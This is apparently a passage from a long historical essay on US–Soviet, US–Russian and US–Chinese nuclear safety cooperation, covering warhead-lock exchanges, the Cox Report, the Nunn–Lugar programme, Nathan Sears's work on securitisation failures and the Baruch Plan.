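In December 1994 the United States and Russia signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement, which let specialists share unclassified technical information about protecting warheads from accidents, theft and unauthorized use. Under a project called TOBOS, Americans and Russians worked on technology to keep warheads secure. They also used a method called "negative guidance", which American scientists had already used with France in the 1970s. The recipient's engineers describe their own design, and the Americans tell them when they are on the wrong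 track, without sharing an American design. For example, if a Russian engineer proposed putting a lock's switch where a thief could reach it through an access panel, an American could say that this wouldn't work and leave the Russian to find a better place.

Negative guidance works badly between strangers, because the recipient has to reveal his design first and the American can reveal something by what he objects to and what he does not. This helps explain why Ding gives so much weight to earlier contact.

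### China's request

The Chinese asked for PALs earlier than Ding's dates suggest. In January 1979, Harold Agnew, then the director of Los Alamos, talked at a banquet in Washington to a Chinese physicist he knew as K. C. Wang. When Wang asked about his interests, Agnew said "defense science". Agnew did not know that Wang, whose full name was Wang Ganchang, had led the experimental work on China's bomb.

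The conversation led to an invitation, and by 1982 Agnew, then a private citizen, had walked through the tunnels of the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur. He brought back rock samples for Los Alamos and a request for help with PALs. The Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories, refused, citing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

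Contacts grew anyway. Five Americans visited Lop Nur in June 1990, and Hecker writes that the Chinese knew three of them were associated with foreign intelligence analysis. In February 1994 a delegation from the Chinese weapons programme toured the three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. The Chinese had also asked to see the Nevada test site, but the Department of Energy did not allow it.

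That May Hecker and his colleagues wrote a paper for the department, arguing that working with Chinese weapons scientists would reduce nuclear danger. They believed that the Chinese had designed their weapons mainly for reliability and depended on careful handling for safety. Chinese weapons apparently lacked one-point safety. A weapon with one-point safety will not produce a significant nuclear explosion if the ordinary explosive around its core accidentally goes off at a single point. The Chinese had also made overtures about weapons safety and security. In July 1994 a State Department official approved exchanges between the laboratories.

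In October Hecker took four colleagues to Mianyang, the headquarters of the Chinese weapons programme. They found primitive buildings and scientists who talked candidly, even about the suppression of the 1989 protests in Tiananmen Square. That week China exploded a nuclear device at Lop Nur, but Hecker learned of it only later. He still recommended cooperation in four areas, including the safety of the weapons.

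Washington allowed much less. The State Department limited the first exchanges to nonproliferation and safeguards, the methods a country uses to track its nuclear material. Officials from six parts of the government supervised the scientists, and most of Washington, in Hecker's words, "was concerned about Chinese espionage" and about Chinese links to the weapons programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Both countries also brought in civilian laboratories. The American weapons scientists lost the close contact they had built through visits with their Chinese counterparts.

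The programme still produced five major workshops in two years and, in June 1998, a week-long demonstration in Beijing of equipment for guarding nuclear material. Hecker and his colleagues hoped, broadly in line with Ding's theory, that work on harmless subjects would build enough trust to take up weapons safety later, but the programme never reached that stage.

### The Cox Report

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under the Republican Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. In October it widened the inquiry to espionage at the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had given the CIA documents with details of seven American warheads, including the W88, one of the most advanced. The committee concluded that China had stolen design information about the most modern American thermonuclear weapons.

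The committee delivered its classified report in January 1999, and on 6 March The New York Times ran a long story about a breach at Los Alamos. Two days later the government announced that it had fired a scientist there, whom officials identified as Wen Ho Lee. Lee spent months in solitary confinement. He was never charged with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. The newspaper later admitted its coverage had fallen short of its standards. Hecker thinks Lee committed serious security violations, but says nobody has proved that China spied at Los Alamos.

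In April 1999, a panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the evidence for the director of the CIA. It agreed that China had obtained secret American weapons information by spying, which had probably sped up Chinese weapons work. But it thought the Chinese had more likely used the information to guide their own designs than to copy American warheads, and it saw no sign yet that they had deployed better weapons because of it. The panel also advised the government to keep up scientific contacts, which might help make Chinese weapons safer and better controlled. Congress and the administration ignored that advice. American officials discouraged contact with the Chinese, and the Chinese government broke off all contact with the laboratories for several years.

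In 2003 Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons complex, wrote to the Chinese offering to resume cooperation. General Qian Shaojun, a senior figure in their weapons programme, asked for a letter saying that the earlier exchanges had been legal and "mutually beneficial". Brooks got Bush administration officials to agree to the word "legal", but they would not accept that the exchanges had benefited the United States, because the Cox Report had suggested otherwise. Qian also refused to compromise. According to Hecker, the Chinese public had believed the spying allegations, and scientists who had spent their lives on China's weapons found that even friends and relatives thought their achievements were stolen.

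*Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes how American and Chinese specialists later worked together on civilian nuclear security and, through Stanford University, on topics such as nuclear terrorism. Official cooperation on nuclear security has since stopped too, according to NTI (2026), a Washington organization that still brings together experts from both countries. Meanwhile, China and Russia built up their own laboratory exchanges from 1992. Hecker's review of Russian sources suggests that these exchanges dealt mainly with science relevant to weapons and little with keeping the weapons safe.

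### Other explanations

The Chinese case broadly fits Ding's pattern, because the technology was complex, the working relationship was weak, and no technology was shared. But in Hecker's account, scientific trust was weak partly because politicians and officials would not let it grow. By 1994, American and Chinese weapons scientists had been visiting each other for years, and both groups were keen to continue. Their governments then narrowed the programme and, after 1999, ended it.

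That makes domestic politics a serious alternative to Ding's explanation. Republicans in Congress wanted to blame the Clinton administration for the loss of technology to China, and after 1999 an official who praised the exchanges would have looked careless about spies. The Russian exchanges faced no political controversy of that size. But politics doesn't explain the refusal of the early 1980s, and even in 1994 the laboratories could not get approval for work on weapons safety. The government had already excluded locks from the programme before the Cox Report ended it.

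The law was less of an obstacle than the refusal to Agnew implied. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids helping a state without nuclear weapons to acquire them, but a lock is not a weapon, and China counts as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty because it tested before 1967, in 1964. American secrecy law was probably a greater obstacle, since modern PALs involve classified weapon designs, but the agreement with Russia shows that the two governments could get around it when they wanted to. The treaty was a real obstacle to helping Pakistan, which first tested in 1998 and so is not a nuclear-weapon state under its definition.

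Pakistan's generals also had a reason to refuse, because a lock made abroad might contain a hidden switch that let its maker turn off the weapons in a war. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Pakistani officials had feared this, and that the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million on other protections for Pakistan's arsenal, including helicopters and night-vision goggles. The same fear helps explain why the idea alone was acceptable to the Soviets in 1963, since an idea cannot contain a hidden switch. It also explains the appeal of negative guidance, under which recipients build the device themselves. This fear fits Ding's distinction between simple and complex technologies but gives a different reason for it, because engineers who fully understood a foreign lock might still refuse to install it.

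The collapse of the Soviet Union is the hardest explanation to set aside. Russia's weapons complex was short of money and demoralized, and American aid under the Nunn–Lugar programme had already begun. The Russians had a strong motive to accept help, and the Americans had an emergency they could explain to Congress. Hecker went to China in 1994 expecting similar turmoil but did not find it. The collapse also made Russia much less of a rival, so work on its warheads in the 1990s is weaker evidence about cooperation between enemies than the 1962 speech.

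The Soviet collapse does not fully explain the cooperation, because the Joint Verification Experiment came more than three years earlier. Without the contacts made through the experiment, the laboratories might have needed much longer to start work in 1992, when speed was important. But the experiment happened because Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted better relations, so the contacts that Ding treats as a cause of cooperation were also a result of it.

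### Four cases

Four cases cannot separate all these explanations. Ding's argument depends on both complexity and trust, but only one of the four cases involves a simple device. That case alone cannot establish whether simple devices are usually easy to share or whether the Kennedy administration was unusually willing. Among the three complex cases, the one success also coincided with the Soviet collapse, a friendlier Congress and a clear legal position. None of the four cases involves a hostile, stable rival receiving a complex safety technology after years of scientific contact, which would be strong evidence for Ding's argument.

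The two cases also measure success differently. In the Soviet case it means that the Americans sent a message, whether or not anyone acted on it, while in the Russian case it means years of joint work. If the test were whether American help made the recipient's weapons safer, the Soviet outcome might have to be classed as unknown.

The argument is more convincing as a description of how such work is done than as a prediction of when it will happen. Hecker's experience supports the description, since the scientists expected to start with easy subjects and reach the weapons only after they trusted each other. But he also writes that the Chinese wanted to learn how American laboratories worked more than they wanted particular secrets. Facts about a warhead go out of date, while a way of doing research "could last forever". The contact needed for Americans to explain a modern lock could therefore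 also help the Chinese build better weapons.

The United States had less to lose from an open exchange with Russia. It had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, so Hecker thought of the Russians as peers. China had carried out 45 and had far more to learn. In Grieco's terms, China would have gained more from an open exchange than the United States, so the officials who worried about this had some grounds for it. The middle version of the critics' claim, that rivals cooperate only where neither gives up an advantage it wants, fits both the Soviet and Chinese cases fairly well.

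The strong version fits less well. If Ding is right that American officials favoured sharing in all four cases, then seeing another country's weapons as a security threat did not stop them from wanting to make those weapons safer. With China, only some officials wanted this, such as Hecker's supporters in the Department of Energy, while others saw China mainly as a thief. Both groups were thinking about national security, but one feared an accident or an unauthorized launch and the other feared the Chinese government. After the Cox Report, the second group prevailed.

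The exchanges with China were also easy to stop because no agreement required the American and Chinese laboratories to keep meeting, as one did for the American and Soviet navies. The laboratories had only a letter of approval from the State Department and a list of subjects they hoped to discuss.

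## Does Nunn–Lugar show rivals cooperating, or one state helping another after a collapse?

Unlike the exchanges with Chinese weapons scientists, the Nunn–Lugar programme had its own law and budget. Congress created it in the last weeks of the Soviet Union, and it is named after its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Through the programme, officially called Cooperative Threat Reduction, the US Defense Department paid to secure and dismantle nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in the former Soviet states. It spent far more money and destroyed far more weapons than the other four measures. It is also the hardest to use as evidence about cooperation between rivals, because for much of the programme's life one side could not pay its own weapons scientists.

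### Where the weapons were

In 1991 the Soviet Union had about 27,000 active nuclear warheads. Some 15,000 were tactical weapons, such as artillery shells and short-range missiles (De Andreis and Calogero, *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy*, 1995). The Soviet armed forces had apparently deployed them in all fifteen republics. The strategic weapons, which could reach the United States, were in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. In September 1991 the CIA counted 3,429 strategic warheads outside Russia, in a secret list first published in *Nunn-Lugar 25th Anniversary Shows Cooperative Security Worked* (Blanton and Savranskaya, 2016). On independence, Ukraine and Kazakhstan would have had the world's third and fourth largest arsenals.

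In August 1991 hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev. The coup failed, and the republics began to leave the Soviet Union. Blair (1992), a former missile officer who studied how states control nuclear weapons, feared that the new states might fight over custody of the weapons, or that control would decay and renegades could seize weapons or sell them on a black market. Tactical weapons worried him most because the army was moving so many of them. The Belfer Center (1992) at Harvard quotes Secretary of State James Baker's phrase "Yugoslavia with nukes". Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, said on television that even if the Soviets kept control of 99 per cent of their weapons, 250 could still escape them.

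Uranium and plutonium for making weapons were a separate problem. The Soviet system had protected them by isolating the people who worked with them and having the secret police watch everyone, so many sites lacked the guards and alarms of an American plant. In 1994 the American embassy reported "holes in the fence". Paying the specialists was another problem. Mikhailov, by then atomic energy minister, told President Boris Yeltsin in July 1993 that the two main weapons laboratories had not paid that month's salaries.

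Some Americans thought Moscow was exaggerating the danger of nuclear chaos. In The National Interest's *Warheads and Soviet Chaos*, a sceptic called Gorbachev's warnings a disingenuous attempt to get Western money. The Soviet system for controlling nuclear weapons had so far held up. Even Carter, whose *Reducing the Nuclear Dangers from the Former Soviet Union* urged quick American action, called its performance impressive because it had kept control through a coup and the collapse of the central government.

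### The bill that failed and the bill that passed

Nunn, a Democrat, chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. He met Gorbachev in Moscow shortly after the coup and came away doubting Gorbachev's assurance that he had never lost control of the weapons. That autumn Nunn and Les Aspin, who chaired the equivalent House committee, proposed letting the president take up to $1 billion from the defence budget to help the Soviet Union, partly with food and medicine. The American economy was weak, and in early November a Democrat won a Senate seat in Pennsylvania on a promise to look after Americans first. Few politicians wanted to vote for foreign aid, and the Bush administration did not push for the proposal, so Nunn and Aspin withdrew it.

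Ashton Carter, a Harvard physicist, and three colleagues had meanwhile finished a study of what might happen to the arsenal as the Soviet state broke up. On 19 November he presented the findings to Nunn and Lugar, a Republican. Two days later the senators invited colleagues from both parties to breakfast to hear them. Nunn and Lugar argued that the United States had spent trillions of dollars defending itself against these weapons and could now help destroy some of them for a tiny fraction of one year's defence budget. In a later essay they described this as meeting the Soviet military threat "at its source".

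The Senate approved the Nunn–Lugar amendment on 25 November by 86 votes to 8, and Congress passed the final version two days later as part of an unrelated bill on transferring tanks to NATO allies. President George H. W. Bush signed it on 12 December. The law allowed up to $400 million for the first year.

Nunn had dropped the proposal when it was seen as foreign aid, but it passed by a huge majority within weeks, once he and Lugar presented it as protection against Soviet warheads. This is unusually direct evidence that security framing can make cooperation easier, although the second bill was also much smaller and senators had heard a frightening briefing between the two attempts. Still, without the change of argument there would probably have been no second vote.

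### Defence money with conditions

The U.S. Congress' *Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991* (1991) follows the same argument. Congress listed three dangers: that the weapons might be divided unsafely among the republics, that somebody might seize, steal, sell or use them, and that weapons or know-how might spread abroad. It declared that helping to prevent these dangers was in the "national security interests of the United States".

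The Defense Department ran the programme and had to fund it from existing defence accounts, though not with money the secretary of defence considered essential to readiness. The department could not spend the money until the White House budget office ruled that it counted as defence spending. The ruling mattered because Congress had capped defence and foreign aid separately, and under the foreign aid cap, help for Moscow would have competed with help for America's allies. Congress also wanted the work to use American technology and technicians where feasible, and told the president to encourage repayment in oil or minerals.

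Before any state could receive help, the president had to certify that it was committed to six things:

- investing substantially in the destruction of its own weapons;
- forgoing military modernization beyond its legitimate defence needs, and not replacing the weapons it destroyed;
- not reusing material from old warheads in new ones;
- helping the United States verify the destruction;
- complying with arms control agreements;
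- respecting human rights, including those of minorities.

This was a lot to ask of a nuclear power, and it would have been hard to ask of one that did not need the money.

### What the money bought

Bush and Yeltsin signed an "umbrella agreement" in June 1992, which gave the programme a legal basis in Russia. That July, *Russian Nuclear Weapons* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, found that most of the programme's $400 million was not yet tied to any project. Congress still raised the ceiling to $800 million over two years, as the legal text published by the Federation of American Scientists shows. Over the following years it gave the Defense Department $300 million to $400 million annually, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*. The Energy and State departments ran related programmes, and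 *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (Woolf 2005) put the total across the government at more than $900 million a year.

The Defense Department mostly supplied equipment and services instead of cash, and American contractors worked with local firms and soldiers. To eliminate an SS-19 missile in Ukraine, for example, crews removed its six warheads for shipment to Russia by rail, took out the fuel, pulled the missile from its silo and cut it up, and then destroyed the silo.

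The programme also paid for secure rail shipments of warheads and better protection at the sites that stored them. Science centres funded by the United States and other countries gave weapons specialists grants for civilian research so that they would not have to look for work in states that wanted a bomb. American and Russian laboratories worked on guarding nuclear material, and some of the people involved had measured each other's test explosions in 1988.

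Auditors checked whether recipients used the help as intended, and the Defense Department reported the results to Congress every year. Its first five reports all concluded that they did, according to a GAO review titled *Cooperative Threat Reduction*. But in 1997 GAO noted that about half of 17 audits of science-centre projects had found weaknesses in how grantees reported their working hours, and that the department had left those audits out of its report. Congress had authorized more than $3 billion by the time GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2001) judged the oversight adequate, though with procedural limits.

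### Warheads, missiles and material

The Defense Department kept a running scorecard of weapons destroyed. Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2022) reproduces the last one, from May 2013:

| | Number around 1994 | Removed or destroyed by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
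| Intercontinental missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 | 652 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 155 |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 40 |
| Nuclear test tunnels and holes | 194 | 194 | 194 |

The programme had also paid for 616 train shipments of warheads, improved security at all 24 of the planned warhead storage sites, and found civilian work for more than 22,000 weapons scientists.

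"Deactivated" means only that crews had taken the warhead off its missile or bomber. Russia dismantled its warheads itself, out of American sight. Arms control treaties already obliged it to give up many of these missiles, so some would have been eliminated without American money, though probably later, and a scorecard cannot show how many.

The 250 lost warheads Cheney warned of never appeared. Blanton and Savranskaya give Nunn–Lugar much of the credit, but the dates suggest it deserves less. The last tactical weapons outside Russia had left Ukraine by early May 1992, a month before the umbrella agreement, and most of the first year's money was still unassigned in July. What remained of the Soviet army moved these weapons, the most easily stolen, with its own trains and guards. It did so under heavy diplomatic pressure from Washington, after Bush and Gorbachev had each announced unilateral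 cuts in tactical weapons in the autumn of 1991. American money may have encouraged the republics to cooperate, but it cannot have paid for much of the move.

The case for the programme is stronger on the slower dangers, especially poorly secured nuclear material. In 1994 Americans working with the Kazakh government removed more than half a ton of highly enriched uranium from a factory at Ust-Kamenogorsk, left there when the Soviet navy abandoned a submarine project. By 2003, however, only 227 of Russia's 600 tonnes of weapons-usable material were at sites with improved protection, according to auditors' figures reported by Bellona, a Norwegian environmental organization.

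### Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus

In Lisbon in May 1992, the three republics promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. They kept the promise at different speeds. De Andreis and Calogero trace much of the difference to each state's relations with Russia.

Belarus had only 81 strategic warheads, on missiles that could be driven away, and many of its politicians wanted closer ties with Moscow. It joined the treaty in July 1993. Kazakhstan had 40 bombers and 104 giant SS-18 missiles with ten warheads each. Kazakhstan shared Moscow's worries about China and wanted American investment in its oil, and it joined in February 1994. President Bill Clinton immediately doubled the $85 million that Washington had promised for dismantling the weapons there.

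Ukraine was harder. In March 1992 it stopped sending tactical weapons to Russia, then resumed a month later under American pressure. When its parliament ratified the START I arms reduction treaty in November 1993, it attached thirteen conditions, said it was not bound by its promise to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty promptly, and asked for security guarantees, economic help and payment for the uranium in the warheads. Russia also distrusted Ukraine. Yeltsin had told Baker in January 1992 that Russia was considering disabling missiles in the other republics by swapping a small part during routine maintenance. The presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States settled most of the dispute in January 1994, and Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty that December. The last warheads left Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus by the end of 1996.

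American money made the bargain easier, and Ukraine could hardly have afforded the work alone. The money was one part of a deal that also included assurances about Ukraine's borders. Keeping the weapons was also a worse option than it looked. A 1994 Russian technical assessment gave the warheads a service life of twelve years, and some were close to that limit. The National Security Archive notes that nostalgia for nuclear status has grown in Ukraine since Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and argues that people who feel it ignore what keeping the weapons would have cost.

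### The critics

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, attacked the programme in the 1990s as a bureaucracy that had outlived the emergency and done relatively little to destroy warheads. Critics also argued that American money for scrapping old missiles let Russia spend more of its own on new ones. Russia did begin deploying a new intercontinental missile, the Topol-M, in 1997.

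The argument about freed money depends on what Russia would have done without American help. Russia would presumably have paid eventually to destroy the missiles that treaties obliged it to destroy, so American help did free some money there. But the evidence suggests that it would have done little to guard and fence its nuclear material. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003) records that Russia never paid its promised $275 million share of a storage site at Mayak, in the Urals. The United States planned to spend $385 million on a smaller one. Russia also failed to maintain security equipment that the Americans had installed, which was going to cost the United States another $171 million. This supports the critics' complaint that Russia let others pay, but weakens their claim that Russia would have done the work itself.

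Russia's refusal to let Americans in did more damage. The same auditors found that the two American departments could not help protect substantial portions of Russia's warheads and material, because Russia would not let them see enough to design the protection or check that it worked. According to GAO, Russia cited its national security. In a longer report of the same month, also titled *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, GAO found little progress in securing dangerous pathogens at the 49 biological sites where the two countries had joint programmes. Access to warhead storage improved later, as the completed work at all 24 sites shows, but access to the military biological laboratories did not.

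Some of the failures were expensive. The Americans built a plant to destroy liquid rocket fuel, then learned that Russia had used the fuel for commercial space launches. In December 2003 the Defense Department's inspector general blamed the department for not negotiating agreements that better defined Russia's obligations, according to the National Academies. GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005) found that management had since improved.

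Congress's own conditions also caused delays. In 2002 the administration of George W. Bush would not certify that Russia was committed to its chemical and biological weapons agreements, and new projects stopped for months until Congress allowed a waiver. Supporters thought this absurd, since dangerous weapons most needed watching when a state was hiding them. But the conditions had helped persuade sceptical members to vote for the programme in 1991, and the members who had won their inclusion were slow to drop them. Congress repealed the certification requirement in 2007.

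### Russia ends the arrangement

By 2012 Russia had oil money and no longer needed American money to destroy its missiles. It had long disliked the terms of the 1992 umbrella agreement, which shielded American contractors from Russian taxes and from liability for accidents. In October it rejected a proposal to renew the agreement, saying the programme was "not consistent with our ideas" about how cooperation should work.

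The two governments signed a narrower arrangement on 14 June 2013, three days before the old agreement expired. Most work on securing nuclear material continued, but the Americans stopped helping to dismantle missiles, bombers and chemical weapons, and Russia took over the cost of that work. Cooperation inside Russia was suspended after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and American law now restricts resuming it. The two countries still worked together for a time to remove highly enriched uranium from other countries, including Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan.

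Russian sites had generally become better at maintaining their own security by the end of the programme's work there, according to an auditors' study described by HSToday, a homeland security trade publication. But outsiders now know few specifics about the sites' condition because American staff can no longer visit. The programme continues elsewhere with more than 30 partner countries, working largely on pathogens and border security.

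### A rival or a patient

Most of what Nunn–Lugar achieved came from helping a state after its collapse. Gorbachev had asked for help. His successors in Moscow could not pay salaries, and for most of the 1990s Americans feared Russia's weakness more than its strength. In Grieco's terms, this made the United States far less sensitive to relative gains. American officials could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on Russia's armed forces without much worry that they were arming an enemy. Critics who say that rivals cannot cooperate under a security framing can fairly reply that there was little rivalry during those years.

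But the rivalry persisted, especially in the Russian security services. In March 1992 Yevgeny Primakov, head of foreign intelligence, warned Yeltsin in a letter that the Americans wanted a full inventory of Russia's nuclear weapons in order to bring them under American control. He also wrote that "mutually beneficial" agreements were possible, especially on the environmental damage from destroying weapons. Yeltsin signed the umbrella agreement three months later. Primakov framed the United States as a threat but still saw something to gain from an agreement with it, much as the Joint Chiefs had with the test ban in 1963.

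The later years tell us more about rivalry, because the programme stayed the same while Russia recovered. The two governments extended the umbrella agreement in June 1999, days after NATO ended its bombing campaign against Serbia, which had enraged Moscow, and again in 2006. Work continued after Russia's war with Georgia in 2008. The programme was therefore less fragile than the weak version of the critics' claim suggests. Its decline began in 2012, before Crimea, when Russia no longer needed the money. Russia's poverty seems to have sustained the programme more than its trust in the United States did, and political hostility then ended what remained.

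Russia's pattern of refusals fits the middle version of the critics' claim. Russia let Americans help cut up missiles it had to scrap or could not afford to keep, but it kept Americans away from warhead dismantlement and military biology, where it had more to hide.

The principle that carries over best is paying to reduce a danger inside another state and counting the cost as self-defence, which doesn't depend on liking the recipient. William Perry, US Defense Secretary from 1994 to 1997, said that the programme bought more security per dollar than any weapons system ever built, though he was one of its architects and nobody can measure the wars or thefts it may have prevented. Supplying equipment and audited services instead of cash also made the programme easier to defend at home. Such an offer is much less persuasive when the other state can pay for its own guards. It then has to consist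 of something money cannot easily buy, such as technical experience.

Specialists can sometimes reduce risks where inspectors cannot go. The National Academies' *A Strategic Vision for Biological Threat Reduction* (2020) credits joint work between scientists with reducing the risk from Soviet biological weapons expertise when political negotiations and inspections had failed. Russia once hosted American-funded projects in its own laboratories. Since relations broke down, it has accused Ukraine of running a secret biological weapons programme with American support, citing Nunn–Lugar work in Ukrainian laboratories as evidence.

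## When did security thinking prevent or undo cooperation?

The five measures from the hotline to Nunn–Lugar can't show how often American and Soviet security officials helped their governments cooperate, because people tend to study the measures that produced something. Five successes would be impressive out of six attempts but not out of two hundred, so historians would have to count every occasion on which the two governments might have cooperated, including those that came to nothing.

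Nobody can count how often security thinking prevented cooperation, because a proposal dropped inside a ministry, unlike a signed treaty, may leave only one memorandum in a closed archive. Several cases are well known, such as the failure of the comprehensive test ban and Moscow's rejection of a direct link between the two militaries in 1984, but there must be many more.

A few more failures cannot show how often security thinking prevents cooperation. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, treat the first attempt to control the atomic bomb as a single observation, because one large shock could have changed the result. They advise readers to rely less on the outcome than on how officials formed their beliefs and made their choices. Studied this way, failures can show whether secrecy, worst-case reasoning or fear of a rival's gains influenced officials who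 rejected a deal, and whether something else would have stopped it anyway.

### Sears on threats to humanity

The broadest comparison of such failures is Nathan Sears's doctoral thesis, which Futerman used against Aschenbrenner. Sears, who finished it shortly before his death in March 2023, asked why states fail to mobilize against dangers that could destroy civilization. The abstract, reprinted on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, lists three detailed case studies: the control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. Futerman's *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024) lists ten cases, adding the spread of nuclear weapons, their prohibition, nuclear winter, the ozone hole, global warming, the climate emergency and the loss of biodiversity.

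In these cases Sears followed the contest between two stories, one about a danger to humanity and one about national survival. He used three variables to explain which story the great powers adopted:

- how stable the distribution of power between states was;
- how much influence the people promoting each story had at home, and what they stood to gain;
- what political leaders believed about the threat.

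He found that the result depended largely on whether the great powers agreed or competed. Where the national security framing prevailed, leaders feared the other state more than the danger itself. Futerman counts four of the ten cases as at least partial successes: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, the spread of nuclear weapons and biological weapons.

Sears counted anything short of a sufficient response to the danger as a failure. That test is much stricter than the one by which the hotline is a success, since the hotline left every warhead in place. His finding is compatible with the five successful measures because governments can agree on a way to warn each other and still fail, by his standard, to deal with nuclear war.

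In *Nathan Sears*, Haydn Belfield (2023) raised two objections to how Sears sorted his cases. He doubted that the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success when the Soviet Union cheated on it, and he asked why the 1972 US–Soviet limits on missile defences did not count as an excellent example of cooperation. Non-proliferation is also difficult to sort, because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted other countries to go without the bomb, so each could support it for purely national reasons. Cooperation in that case did not require either country to set aside national security thinking.

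### How the bomb became permanent

Rivalry may not be the whole explanation. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, published in the European Journal of International Relations in January 2026, builds on Sears's work to explain why nuclear weapons have lasted. Lock-in means that a technology stays in use because the institutions that have grown up around it make it hard to remove.

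The article's first explanation is timing. When a technology is new, governments can still change course but don't yet agree on how dangerous it is. By the time they agree, armies, laboratories and alliances depend on it. Theorists call this the Collingridge dilemma. In 1945 and 1946 leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control of atomic energy, but President Harry Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it.

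The second explanation is that deterrence looks reasonable in any single year, even though it is a bad bargain over centuries. Nuclear weapons may make major war rarer while making it far more destructive when it comes. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year. A president serving four years then faces a risk of about 4 per cent, while his country faces a risk of about 63 per cent over a century. Each generation gets most of the benefit and leaves much of the expected harm to later ones. Surveys have found that many Americans and Russians think nuclear war has a sizeable chance of killing them, yet few name it among their country's biggest problems.

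Uchaev and Kvartalnov, in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, reach a related conclusion from the atomic debates of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987 to 1992. They argue that officials in a world of separate states tend to "eternalize" global threats, treating them as permanent. On either account, a government could refuse to give up nuclear weapons without thinking especially badly of its rival. Security framing makes the refusal easier to defend, but officials might well have refused without it.

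### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its government was considering giving them up. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal asked a group of experts, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, for a plan. The experts proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. It would spread the plants among many countries so that no state would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

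Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch kept most of the plan but added fixed penalties for violators, which no country would be able to veto in the Security Council. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, the earlier plan had deliberately left out enforcement so as not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch also left mining and refining to private companies.

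The order of the steps did more to make the plan unacceptable. Baruch wanted the authority to begin by surveying uranium resources, including those in the Soviet Union, while the United States kept its weapons until the controls worked. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the Americans could withdraw partway through after giving up little. Five days after Baruch's speech in June, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed disarming first. Every state would destroy its atomic bombs within three months, each would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay.

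Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Both might have ended up equally safe if they had completed either plan, but a government that expects the other to quit halfway will compare what each side gains at every stage. Secrecy added to the problem. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviets about the bomb project and begin talks before it succeeded, but they did not. By the time of Baruch's speech, the discovery of a Soviet spy ring had given Americans a reason to guard their secrets more closely.

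In late December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviets then opposed it in the Security Council. Carnegie Endowment (2005) attributes Stalin's refusal partly to progress on his own bomb, though he did not test one until 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that more than one cause would have been enough on its own. The two governments were already quarrelling over Iran and eastern Europe, and by the middle of 1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda. The plan also relied on experts' mistaken belief that the proposed international authority could supply countries with "denatured" uranium fit only for power stations, which is not possible in the way they imagined. There is also less evidence about Moscow than about Washington. The Wilson Center's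 *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* introduces documents from Stalin's personal files, but they mostly concern the last three months of 1946, when the plan had little chance of being adopted.

Security reasoning therefore explains the proposal's terms better than its failure. It also helped create the proposal, because fear of atomic war persuaded people who normally thought in terms of national power to consider giving up the US atomic monopoly. Secretary of State James Byrnes had hoped the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with, and accepted a cooperative plan after he saw that it had not.

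Baruch also spoke for humanity, calling his plan "the last, best hope of earth". To Moscow, it looked like a way for Washington to keep the American nuclear monopoly for as long as it liked. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023), a response to Sears, asks whether such appeals mean "safeguarding humanity or globalising power", a distinction that was hard to draw in 1946.

### Multiple warheads

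On 26 May 1972, the day after the two navies signed their agreement in Moscow, Nixon and Brezhnev signed two more. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each country to two missile defence sites. An interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers (land-based silos and submarine tubes) for five years, but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. A 1972 study for the US Congress accurately described the agreements as limits on "quantitative deployment".

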